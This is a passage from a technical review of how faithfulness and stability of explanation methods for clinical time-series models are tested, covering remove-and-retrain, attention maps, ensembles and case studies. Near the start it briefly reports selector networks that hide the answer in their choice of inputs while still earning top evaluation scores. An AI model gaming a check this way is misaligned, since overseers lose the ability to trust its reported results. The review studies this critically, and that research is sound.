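Developers can also prepare the model for missing inputs by adding randomly masked records to its training data, which Hsia and colleagues describe as one of several proposed remedies. A hospital could use this model, so the test would examine the same model that makes the predictions. The masking still has to resemble the test, because a network trained on records with scattered gaps may not cope when the test removes six hours of blood pressure readings.

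EVAL-X, the checking network that Jethani and colleagues used to expose hidden codes in L2X, also learns from randomly masked inputs. But Hsia and colleagues designed selectors that encode the answer in their choice of inputs and still get the best possible EVAL-X scores. So although a low score can expose a hidden code, a selector with a high score may still be using one.

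## Retraining on the selected half of the record

When a model has been trained only on complete records, researchers can train a new one on records with missing stretches. The training and test data then match, so a loss of accuracy reflects missing information rather than unfamiliar input. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for image classifiers and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

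### How remove-and-retrain works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original data, and use an explanation method to score every input in every training and test record.
2. In each record, replace the highest-scoring inputs, for example the top 10%, with an uninformative value such as the average.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training records and measure its accuracy on the altered test records.
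4. Repeat this for larger fractions, for randomly chosen inputs and for several random starting points.

The better the explanation method, the further accuracy should fall below the level for random removal.

Hooker and colleagues showed that retraining makes a large difference. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input. Integrated gradients and two other standard methods seemed to work when the network was not retrained, but after retraining they were no better than random removal, and often worse.

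They also built a dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until they started removing the informative inputs.

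### Halving the record with GARLIC

Wang and colleagues used a version of this test on GARLIC, their intensive care model. GARLIC weights the sensors at each time step, passes the result through a recurrent network and then weights the time steps. The method scores individual measurements by multiplying the two sets of weights, then tracing the products back through a learned table of links between sensors and through attention over the preceding hours. GARLIC fills gaps with estimates, and the method divides any importance assigned to an estimate equally among the actual measurements from that sensor.

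Like LAXCAT's joint weights, these scores do not measure contributions to the prediction, and they ignore how the recurrent network mixes information across hours. The rule for gaps favours rare measurements, since a single lactate reading would receive the importance of every filled-in lactate value. In four example patients, rarely measured sensors did get higher scores per measurement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to each rare reading carrying more of the information about its sensor, but the rule alone could produce the same pattern.

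For the test, they kept the top-scoring half of each record, a random half or the bottom half, and retrained the model from scratch each time. They did the same for three older attention models. The average AUROC over five runs on the PhysioNet 2012 mortality data was:

| Model | All inputs | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARLIC | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.747 | 0.711 |
| RETAIN | 0.831 | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.762 |
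| IMV-LSTM | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| DARNN | 0.798 | 0.739 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

About 95% of the cells in this grid are empty, so the halves presumably include only measured cells. If empty cells were included, the top half could contain every measurement in the record.

GARLIC lost less than one point with its top half and almost 12 points with a random half. Its scores followed the same order on the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis data, from 0.910 with all inputs to 0.880 with the top half, then 0.847 and 0.825. The drop with the top half was larger there, at about three points, and the scores for the three halves were closer together. RETAIN's bottom half did nearly as well as its top half, so its ranking hardly separated useful measurements from useless ones. Both halves did better than a random half, which is odd because a random half should fall between them. The random results varied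 a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for RETAIN, but the same oddity appears in the sepsis data.

### Two lenient statistical tests

Wang and colleagues report that GARLIC passed all eight of their statistical tests, while each older model passed four or five. Half of these are equivalence tests, which check whether the top half performs practically as well as the full record. With $\bar{d}$ as the average difference between the two over the five runs, SE as its standard error and $\delta$ as the largest difference that counts as negligible, they calculate

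$$t_1 = \frac{\bar{d} + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar{d} - \delta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

The two results count as equivalent if $t_1$ is significantly above zero and $t_2$ is significantly below it.

The conclusion depends on the equivalence margin $\delta$, which was 5 points for AUROC and 10 points for AUPRC. Both margins are too wide. On the mortality data, 12 of the 15 competing models had an average AUROC within 5 points of GARLIC's, yet the paper presents GARLIC as a clear improvement over them. On the sepsis data, GARLIC's AUPRC fell from 0.553 to 0.482 when it was retrained on the top half, and this still counted as equivalent. A fixed margin is also easier for weak models to meet. DARNN's AUPRC fell from 0.209 to 0.171, a larger proportional loss than GARLIC's, but it passed with a much smaller p-value (0.0004 against 0.04).

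The other four tests use Page's L, which checks for a trend in the predicted order: full record, top half, random half, bottom half. Each run ranks the four results from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), and

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{4} i\,R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks for condition $i$, counting upwards from the bottom half. With five runs, a perfect order gives 150 and chance gives an average of 125.

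A model can pass this test even if its ranking is worthless, because the full record nearly always does best. If the full record came first in every run and the three halves followed in random order, $L$ would average 140, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. RETAIN passed on the mortality data with a p-value of 0.013. GARLIC's p-values were all 0.0004 or lower, which indicates that the predicted order mostly held. Testing the three halves alone would have been more informative. The clearest evidence for GARLIC is that its top half beat a random half by about 11 points on mortality and 3 on sepsis.

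### Thirteen methods on MIMIC-IV

Before GARLIC, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, applied the full procedure to predictions of death in hospital. They used the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive care stays, with 164 variables, and removed inputs in steps of 10%. They summarised each method by the area under the curve of performance against the fraction removed, which is roughly the average performance over all steps. A lower area is better. For AUPRC, the areas for three of their five models were:

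| Method | IMV-LSTM | Transformer | Temporal convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.669 | 0.662 | 0.605 |
| The model's own attention | 0.533 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.465 | 0.588 | 0.593 |
| Occlusion | 0.684 | 0.653 | 0.609 |
| Feature ablation | 0.408 | 0.425 | 0.479 |
| ArchDetect | 0.382 | 0.379 | 0.446 |

Attention was clearly better than random removal but worse than integrated gradients, which agrees with most of Yeo and colleagues' results without retraining. ArchDetect did best on every model. It inserts one of the patient's values into a record of zeros and measures how much the output changes.

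The gap between occlusion and feature ablation is hard to explain because both replace inputs with a baseline value and record the change in output. Yet one did about as well as random removal and the other came second. Implementation details may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

Meng and colleagues also found that ArchDetect selected similar variables for all five models: every pair of models shared at least 40 of their top 50. They consider this agreement necessary for a correct method because, they reason, the true set of important features is unique. But even if the data had only one such set, two models could still rely on different measurements.

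### A different model takes the test

The retrained model may use inputs that the original ignored, so a retraining test measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data, and only indirectly what the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely also informative to the original model.

If accuracy does not drop when a new model is trained without the selected inputs, the selection may still be faithful to the original model. In the cancer study by Lübberstedt and colleagues, a selection that highlighted age would have been faithful but would have failed a retraining test, because a new model trained without age did almost as well.

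A selection can also pass the retraining test without containing any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with a two-input example. In a clinical version of that example, only lactate predicts the outcome. Some models use lactate, while others, which are poor, use temperature. A faithful method highlights temperature for the poor models, but removing temperature and retraining doesn't reduce performance, so the method scores badly. A rule that highlights lactate for every model, without examining any of them, gets a perfect score.

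The shape of a selection also affects accuracy after retraining. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Blurring an explanation, which makes its selections more compact, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model.

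Patient records probably have the same bias. A network can often infer a missing heart rate from the hours on either side, but not if six consecutive hours are missing. Methods that favour consecutive hours, such as Dynamask with its smoothness term, could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. A fairer control would remove random stretches of the same lengths as the selected ones.

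### Redundant measurements

When inputs overlap, a retraining test can miss a faithful selection. If a model uses creatinine and the method correctly highlights it, a model retrained without creatinine can use estimated kidney filtration instead and perform almost as well. This problem was probably severe in the MIMIC-IV study, because Meng and colleagues filled gaps with earlier and later measurements. Removing one lactate value often leaves identical copies in neighbouring hours. Random removal accordingly lowered performance only slightly. IMV-LSTM's average AUROC over all steps was 0.915, compared with 0.955 on the full record.

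Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, recalculate the importance scores after each round of retraining. If one round removes creatinine, a faithful method should highlight filtration in the retrained model, and the next round removes it. They tested this on text, including the diabetes and anaemia tasks that Jain and Wallace had used. Their score is 0% if a method does no better than random removal, and 100% if its first removals lower performance as much as hiding every word.

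For the LSTM, attention scored 66.5% on diabetes and integrated gradients scored 11.4%. On anaemia, they scored 7.6% and 4.9%. Attention was among the best methods for diabetes but barely better than random removal for anaemia, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model. They also note that the test evaluates a type of network rather than one trained copy of it. A hospital would need a different test to check the model it has installed.

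### Patterns that reveal the outcome

The choice of removed cells can reveal the label, much as a learned selector can encode the label in its selection. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, which showed which pixels had been removed but nothing of the image. With masks from one explanation method, the network classified almost 80% of cases correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

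Such leakage could explain RETAIN's odd result. The bottom half is everything outside the top half, so both selection patterns contain the same information about the patient, while a random pattern contains none. A retrained model could use this information to do better on either selected half than on a random half. The same leakage could affect GARLIC because its inputs indicate whether each cell contains a measurement. Removing these indicators lowered its AUROC for sepsis from 0.910 to 0.822. If masking a cell also switches off its indicator, the retrained model receives the selection pattern directly.

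Leakage affects the two halves of GARLIC's test differently. Madsen and colleagues note that in a removal test, leakage can only make a method look worse, because it helps the retrained model recover. The model retrained on GARLIC's bottom half did badly despite any such help, so leakage cannot explain that result. But when researchers keep the top half, leakage makes the method look better, and it may explain part of the near-perfect 0.856. Training a model only on which cells were kept, without their values, would be a simple control.

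Rong and colleagues instead disguise the pattern by replacing each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. They ranked methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 with the usual fixed value to 0.61 with the blend. Retraining then hardly changed the rankings, so they recommend skipping it, which cuts computation by about 99%. On a hospital record, however, a blend of neighbouring lactate values would restore most of what the test was meant to remove. Song and colleagues also found that blurring still improved the scores.

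*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) eliminates the leak by using masks that depend on neither the image nor its label. The same fix cannot work for the selections that clinicians would see, because those are supposed to depend on the patient's record.

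## Whether selections stay the same across retrained models and adjacent time steps

Researchers can also test explanations on intact records by training the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers it starts from, and checking whether both copies highlight the same cells for the same patient. With a single model, they can check whether its selection changes when the record grows by one time step. A selection is stable if it changes little in these comparisons.

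### A thousand copies of one attention model

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 copies of an LSTM with attention, each from different random starting values. The tasks were predicting death and sorting patients into groups by severity. Attention scores for individual patients differed significantly between copies, and visual inspection showed that attention was not consistently concentrated on the same combinations of variable and time. They conclude that attention is an unreliable explanation for clinical decisions.

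With so many copies, a few failed training runs can't account for the result. The result also extends what Wiegreffe and Pinter saw in eight copies of a text model. But visual inspection doesn't show how much the maps disagree, because two maps can look different and still share most of their highest-scoring cells.

This finding means the weights can't be treated as facts about the patient. Every retrained copy of the model receives the same patient record, so if one copy selects lactate and another selects breathing rate, neither selection shows which measurement matters most to the illness.

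Yadav and Subbian also take the inconsistency as evidence against faithfulness, which is harder to justify. Two copies of the model may rely on different measurements, in which case faithful explanations should differ. If they rely on the same measurements, the inconsistent attention weights are wrong for at least one copy. The inconsistency alone can't show which of these occurred.

Fan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that attention is an effective tool "when leveraged properly". The two findings are compatible because Fan and colleagues tested gradient-weighted attention rather than raw attention weights, and compared each explanation only with the model that produced it.

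### Equal accuracy, different inputs

Clinical models that differ only in their starting values can rely on different inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows this with recurrent networks that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Underspecification means that the training data and the accuracy target leave several models equally acceptable.

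The researchers shifted each test record by a fixed number of hours, so that a blood test from the early morning might seem to come from the afternoon. They then also removed every blood test outside a basic panel relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Performance fell, and it varied more between networks than it had on the original records, although a model that relied only on the patient's physiology should have made the same predictions as before.

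Two of the networks were LSTMs that differed only in their random starting values. The alterations substantially changed the predicted risks of both, but the second was far more sensitive. Some risks crossed the alarm threshold as a result, and most of these crossings occurred for different patients or at different times in the two networks.

A faithful explanation should therefore give the time of day and the pattern of test orders more importance in the second network than in the first. A method that made the same selection for both would have hidden a real difference. This doesn't show that the thousand attention models differed for the same reason, but it does show that this is plausible.

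### A test that separates the two cases

One way to tell a real difference between models from a faulty explanation is to exchange their selections. Take two equally accurate models, A and B, that give a patient similar risks but highlight different cells, $S_A$ and $S_B$. Remove each selection in turn and run both models on both altered records. If $\Delta_A(S)$ is the fall in A's predicted risk when the cells in $S$ are missing, the test calculates

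$$D = \big[\Delta_A(S_A) - \Delta_A(S_B)\big] + \big[\Delta_B(S_B) - \Delta_B(S_A)\big]$$

If the explanations are faithful, each model should react more strongly to losing its own selection, and $D$ should be well above zero. Suppose the display marks lactate for model A and blood pressure for model B. The falls in risk, in percentage points, might be:

| Situation | A without lactate | A without blood pressure | B without lactate | B without blood pressure | $D$ |
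|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models use different inputs | 12 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Both models use lactate | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the selections differ because the models differ. In the second row, the models behave identically, and the selection for B is wrong.

The two selections need to be the same size, and the replacement value matters as much as in any other removal test. Redundancy can produce a misleading zero, so the researcher should also run both models with only the selected cells kept.

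A set of 1,000 models contains 499,500 pairs, so it would be well suited to testing whether attention reflects what the models use. If it does, two models with very different attention should also differ in how their predictions change when the same measurements are removed. If the two kinds of difference are unrelated, the variation in attention is mostly noise.

When an explanation method has its own trained parts, researchers can retrain only the explainer and leave the risk model unchanged, so any change in the selection must come from the explainer. When Yeo and colleagues retrained the selector in their temporal island method five times, its rankings of concepts had an average correlation of 0.87. Other learned explanations are less repeatable. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of the features its autoencoder found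 recurred across three training runs with different random starting values, and advises against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

### When a hospital retrains its model

When a hospital updates its model, the highlighted cells will probably change even if accuracy stays the same. Using the same random seed makes a training run repeatable, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed, and new patient data can change the model even if the seed stays the same.

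Before switching models, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same stored records and exchange their selections as described above, which can reveal two problems that comparing accuracy would miss. If the new model does rely on different measurements, clinicians need to know. For example, it might depend more on when staff order tests, which would matter if the laboratory changed its schedule. If the models react alike but their selections differ, the hospital has a reason to stop showing the selections.

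### Weights can be stable without being informative

In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) retrained four attention models ten times each, using a slightly different part of the data each time. The models identified people with diabetes among 33,065 participants in a Korean health survey. Each participant had a single record with no time dimension, but the results illustrate how stable selections can be misleading.

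Two of the models learned ordinary attention weights. The other two drew each weight from a normal distribution to allow for uncertainty, and their training included a penalty that pulled the distribution towards a standard form. The table shows the average correlation between the weights from different training runs, and the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared weights. The index is 1 if a single variable has all the weight and about 0.008 if the weight is spread evenly over all 127 variables.

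| Model | AUROC | Correlation between runs | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.236 |
| Twenty attention layers | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| One layer, with uncertainty | 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Twenty layers, with uncertainty | 0.976 | 0.66 | 0.010 |

The uncertainty models were much more stable, but their weights were spread almost evenly. Kim and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the runs agree. The weights are then stable largely because they differ so little between variables.

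Kim and colleagues deliberately included fasting blood glucose, a very strong indicator of diabetes, but it was not among the six highest-weighted variables in any of the four models. The amount of walking ranked first in both uncertainty models. Kim and colleagues suggest this may reflect patients trying to manage their diabetes.

Glucose's absence makes the weights implausible, but it doesn't prove that the models ignored glucose. The weights are also a poor guide to contributions because of how the study coded its data. Recorded values ran from 0 to 1, but the study entered missing answers as 99,999. A weight of 0.01 on a missing answer therefore gives a product of about 1,000, far more than any weight on a recorded value could give.

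### The same patient five minutes later

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, also by Yadav and Subbian, examines how selections change between neighbouring time steps. They used seven-day HiRID records, each with 231 variables at 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 cells. At each step, the model predicted whether circulatory failure would begin within 12 hours. The study defined this as lactate above 2 mmol/L with either low blood pressure or treatment with a drug that acts on the blood vessels. The model was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.972 and an AUPRC of 0.681 when fewer than 5% of the cases were positive.

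Most explanation methods produce a separate map of the whole grid for each prediction. One patient therefore has 2,016 maps containing about 939 million scores, and there is no agreed way to combine them. The study applied 14 methods to two patients and, for the methods with separate maps, compared the maps at two neighbouring time steps per patient. The maps from gradient, Shapley and occlusion methods changed sharply within five minutes, although both patients were already in circulatory failure. Yadav and Subbian regard such changes as a failure of the methods, because a patient's condition should rarely change so fast.

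Part of the change may come from how the maps were compared. The gradient and Shapley methods gave their highest scores to the current time step and left earlier steps almost empty. If the model always relies on the latest blood pressure reading, the map for step 199 marks the reading at step 199, and the map for step 200 marks the one at step 200. The two selections share no cells, even though the model is doing the same thing. Comparing measurements by their age, such as "the latest reading" or "one hour old", would show that the selections match.

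A sudden change in the selections can also be faithful. A new lactate result may replace a forward-filled value between two steps, and it makes sense for a model that predicts circulatory failure to respond. A more useful test would check across many patients whether selections change most when the inputs or the predicted risk change.

The study also found that several occlusion, ablation and permutation maps gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction, which is stronger evidence against those methods. The network blocks all later time steps, so those measurements could not have affected its output. These scores are wrong however smooth the map looks, although the fault may lie in how the software handles models with many outputs.

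### Smooth masks and faithful masks

Yadav and Subbian favour Dynamask and Extremal Mask because their importance scores varied less from one step to the next. But Dynamask's loss penalises changes between neighbouring steps, so its smoothness partly reflects that penalty. Extremal Mask, as Enguehard published it, has no such penalty, so its smooth maps are somewhat better evidence than Dynamask's.

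The comparison also involves two kinds of smoothness. The study judged most of the non-mask methods by how much the scores changed between maps. Each mask method produced one map for the whole stay, so there were no separate maps for steps 199 and 200 to compare, and the study judged these methods by how smoothly the scores changed within the map.

Two patients from a test set of 5,069 stays are too few to show how often any method fails, particularly because Yadav and Subbian chose patients with complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure. RETAIN's results are also a reason not to rely on smoothness alone. Its scores were smooth over time, but they varied little between inputs and became high mainly after circulatory failure had begun, so Yadav and Subbian did not recommend it.

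Yadav and Subbian did not test whether removing the highlighted cells changed the prediction. In later removal tests by Yeo and colleagues, Dynamask scored below integrated gradients on all five models under the main replacement rule, though they had to adapt Dynamask to their models. Choosing a method for its smooth maps could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one. Yadav and Subbian intend the maps for developers, not for bedside use, but a developer who trusts an unfaithful map may try to fix the wrong part of a model.

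A randomisation check, like the one Tonekaboni and colleagues ran on FIT, could show how much of a Dynamask mask comes from the penalty. A mask fitted to a network with random weights would probably still be smooth, because the penalty is the same for any network. If it also highlighted mostly the same hours and sensors as the trained model's mask, the trained model's mask would reveal little about what the model had learned.

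### Averaging over an ensemble

Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, dealt with instability by training ten convolutional networks and averaging their explanations. Each network scores time steps using class activation mapping:

$$r_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k z_{k,t}\Big)$$

Here $z_{k,t}$ is the output of filter $k$ at time $t$, and $w_k$ is the weight that connects the filter to the predicted class. The method rescales each network's scores to run from 0 to 1, then calculates the mean and standard deviation across networks at each time step. The standard deviation measures how much the networks' scores differ.

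Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the method on recordings of single heartbeats, some showing a heart attack, and on artificial series with nine planted time steps. To measure stability, they retrained the single networks and the ensembles and calculated the share of top-ranked steps that two versions shared.

| Measure | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats: agreement on the top 5 of 96 steps | 0.57 | 0.82 |
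| Heartbeats: agreement on the top 15 of 96 steps | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Artificial data: agreement on the top 5 of 250 steps | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Artificial data: share of planted steps in the top 9 | 0.703 | 0.736 |

Two random selections of five heartbeat steps would agree on only about 5%, so even the single networks' selections were far from random. The ensemble's selections were much more stable, but they matched the planted steps only slightly better. Averaging reduces errors that vary between networks but not errors they all share.

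The method also has an optional filter, which sets a time step's score to zero if the standard deviation of its scores across the networks is higher than the average for that record. Suppose four networks give one step scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and another step 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The standard deviations are about 0.06 and 0.47. If the average for the record is 0.17, the filter keeps the first step and removes the second, even though two networks gave the second step scores of 0.9 or higher.

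The filtered map therefore shows where the networks agree, which is not the same as what the ensemble used. Because the threshold is the record's average, the filter always removes at least one step, even when the networks agree closely. Showing the mean and standard deviation together would be more informative.

In one example, the networks correctly predicted an infection after surgery from 20 days of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The average map highlighted several stretches, but filtering left only the rise around days 12 and 13. That timing is plausible, because the marker usually falls after surgery and rises again if an infection develops. The highlighted days are only approximate, though, because the network's three layers of filters together cover 13 time steps, so a score on day 13 can depend on values from day 7 to day 19.

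The averaged explanation at least describes the networks that made the prediction when all ten are used together, but it can misdescribe a single network if the hospital uses only that one. Averaged SHAP rankings can have the same problem.

*Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) estimates uncertainty without training an ensemble. It uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to generate repeated versions of a mask. Users can then prioritise cells with high importance and low uncertainty. Training also penalises variation in the masks, so a small spread may partly reflect the penalty. The method doesn't retrain the risk model, so the spread can't replace a direct comparison of retrained models.

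### Training models to agree

Another approach is to change the models so that their explanations become more alike. Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, train several networks together, varying only the random seed or the order of the training data. A further network, the discriminator, tries to tell from an explanation which of them produced it. The prediction networks minimise

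$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(m_i(x), y\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(D(E_i(x)), i\big)\Big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. The first term rewards network $m_i$ for predicting the outcome $y$ correctly. The second rewards it for an explanation $E_i(x)$ that the discriminator $D$ can't trace back to $m_i$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The final prediction is the average over all the networks.

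On tabular data from MIMIC-IV, this raised the consistency of SHAP explanations from 0.024 to 0.101, still well below the 0.445 the method reached on a small breast cancer dataset. Watson and colleagues also note that the networks could defeat the discriminator by giving every input the same importance. However, the networks would then have to make the same prediction for every patient, which the first term discourages.

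If the networks come to rely on the same inputs, their explanations can be both stable and faithful. But the loss rewards similar explanations rather than similar use of the inputs, so researchers still need removal tests to check whether the networks' use of the inputs has changed or only their explanations.

Developers can also restrict the inputs directly. In a preliminary experiment from the underspecification study, a kidney injury model trained without the time of day performed just as well on the standard test data. Retrained versions of such a model can't differ in how much they rely on the timestamp itself, but they could still infer the hour from patterns in the remaining measurements, so it would be worth repeating the time-shift test without it.

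## What highlighted inputs have revealed in patient data

Researchers have to suspect that a model uses the time of day before they can run a time-shift test. They can form such suspicions by looking at what the model highlights in real patients. A typical case study shows the map of highlighted inputs for a few patients, or an average over many, and compares it with medical knowledge. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of explainable AI research, reports that 33% of papers evaluated their explanations only with anecdotal evidence, though the share was falling.

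Unexpected highlights are more useful than plausible ones because they give researchers something specific to check. If an explanation of a sepsis model highlights an antibiotic order, researchers can check whether the order affects the prediction, for instance by deleting it and running the model again. Most readers will accept a highlighted high lactate without checking further, even though the model may have relied on something else. Finding a real problem through an unexpected highlight also doesn't prove that the model used the other highlighted inputs.

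### Drugs that stand in for doctors' decisions

In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with attention to predict sepsis, heart attack and the use of vancomycin, an antibiotic, for each day of an intensive care stay. They used 56,841 MIMIC-III stays of at least two days, cut off after 14 days, with up to 225 inputs per day.

| Target | AUROC, same day | AUROC, next day | Precision, next day | Share of cases caught, next day |
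|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.952 | 0.876 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Heart attack | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Vancomycin | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Only the next-day results are predictions, because the same-day model receives data from the day it classifies. A precision of 0.02 means about 49 of every 50 heart attack alarms were false. Kaji and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data for this target, which included only stays with a heart attack.

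Their attention layer weights the days separately for each variable $k$:

$$a_k = \text{softmax}(W_k x_k), \qquad y_k = a_k \odot x_k$$

Here $x_k$ holds the variable's 14 daily values, and the LSTM receives the weighted values $y_k$. Each variable's weights add up to one over the stay, so they show which days counted most for that variable, but not how it compares with other variables. If nitroglycerin has a weight of 0.5 on one day and heart rate has about 0.07 on all 14, nitroglycerin would rank higher that day even if heart rate influenced the prediction far more. The softmax also makes the weight on day 3 depend on the values from days 4 to 14, so a map of a completed stay can differ from the one a doctor would have had on day 3.

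Kaji and colleagues show maps for three patients, each of whom had one of the three target events. On the day of the heart attack, the model attended most to nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain caused by heart disease. Before sepsis, it attended to the antibiotic ceftriaxone and to ranitidine, which protects severely ill patients from stomach ulcers. Before the third patient received vancomycin, the leading inputs included another antibiotic, cefepime, and phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure. The researchers withheld troponin from the heart attack model and vancomycin from the vancomycin model because those inputs would have revealed the outcome, but the remaining drugs still reflected what doctors had already concluded.

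This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to warn clinicians early. A doctor who prescribes ceftriaxone already suspects an infection, so an alarm based on that prescription comes too late to raise the suspicion. The patients who most need an alarm have infections that nobody has noticed and are not yet receiving antibiotics. Kaji and colleagues write that such a model "would simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them".

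The AUROCs don't measure how well the models would give early warning. They are calculated over every day of the stay, including days when a patient already had sepsis or was already receiving vancomycin, which doctors usually continue for several days. Scoring only the days before the first sign of treatment would better test early warning.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models can predict patient outcomes from records of clinicians' actions, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The fullest model received demographic and admission details and the first day's charges, which list tests and drugs but no results. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full records. The figures were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and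 0.86 for long stays. The comparison is loose, because the published models came from only two hospitals, and the first day's charges cover just half an hour for a patient who arrives at 11:30 pm.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should beat these scores before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. They also describe how a model that relies on doctors' actions could mislead a doctor. For example, a doctor might order a test for a dangerous condition, get a normal result and rule the condition out. The model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered, and the doctor may then depart from normal care to find out why.

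Given these results, the drugs probably mattered to the models Kaji and colleagues trained, but attention alone does not establish this. Retraining without the drug inputs would have shown how much accuracy depended on them. The data preparation may have made the models depend more on these inputs. To remove recording errors, Kaji and colleagues replaced values above the 95th percentile with the median, which would have made many of the most abnormal measurements look ordinary. The drug inputs recorded only whether staff had given each drug, so they probably lost less information.

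Some of their other interpretations show how easy it is to find an explanation for an attention map. They suggest that attention to lisinopril and furosemide, which lower blood pressure, may reflect their use in septic patients whose pressure is already low. This is hard to believe because doctors would usually avoid lowering it further. For warfarin, which prevents clotting, they suggest instead that doctors stop giving it during severe infections. They explain attention to diastolic blood pressure by either a fall that signals shock or a rise that follows treatment with fluids. The attention weights don't indicate direction, so they are consistent with both explanations.

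### A gait model that ignored the left foot

Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, presents attention as a way to find faults in a dataset. The data are public recordings of 260 people who walked ten metres, turned round and walked back, with motion sensors on the head, lower back and both feet. A separate convolutional network summarises each sensor's signal, and an attention layer weights the four summaries. Sadeghsalehi trained one model for each of four tasks and averaged the weights over the test recordings:

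| Task | People in test set | AUROC | Head | Lower back | Left foot | Right foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or healthy | 4 and 11 | 0.821 | 32.9% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 52.5% |
| Hip osteoarthritis or healthy | 2 and 12 | 0.990 | 6.3% | 22.7% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Stroke or healthy | 8 and 11 | 0.950 | 22.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Parkinson's disease or stroke | 4 and 7 | 0.657 | 51.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% | 1.5% |

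The second and third rows are suspicious. Stroke often weakens one side of the body, so a clinician would compare the two feet, yet the model gave the left foot almost no weight. Sadeghsalehi checked the publication describing the dataset and found right/left counts of 15/0 for hip osteoarthritis and right/left/ambidextrous counts of 47/2/0 for stroke. Sadeghsalehi concluded that nearly all of these patients were affected on the right and that the model had learned to detect an abnormal right foot. If so, it might miss patients affected on the left.

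However, "ambidextrous" describes people who use both hands equally well, so the counts may record handedness rather than the affected side. *TSDGNet* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset and lists 15 people with hip osteoarthritis and 49 with stroke, so the counts cover everyone in both groups, which is consistent with handedness. It would be very unusual for 47 of 49 strokes to affect the same side, but unremarkable for 47 of 49 people to be right-handed. The confound remains unconfirmed until someone checks which side was affected in each patient.

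Sadeghsalehi's group sizes also need correcting. The paper reports 143 people with Parkinson's disease and 44 with hip osteoarthritis, whereas Ye and colleagues count 24 and 15. The larger numbers equal the totals for all neurological and all orthopaedic patients in the dataset. The test sets of four and two people fit the smaller groups, so the mistake is probably in the paper's description, not in the labels used for training.

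The last task gives another reason for doubt. Sadeghsalehi suggests that the model ignored the right foot in this task because it had identified that sensor as a confounder. But each model started from random values and was trained only on its own task, so the other tasks could not have influenced this one. If nearly all the stroke patients had been affected on the right, the right-foot sensor should have helped to distinguish them from people with Parkinson's disease.

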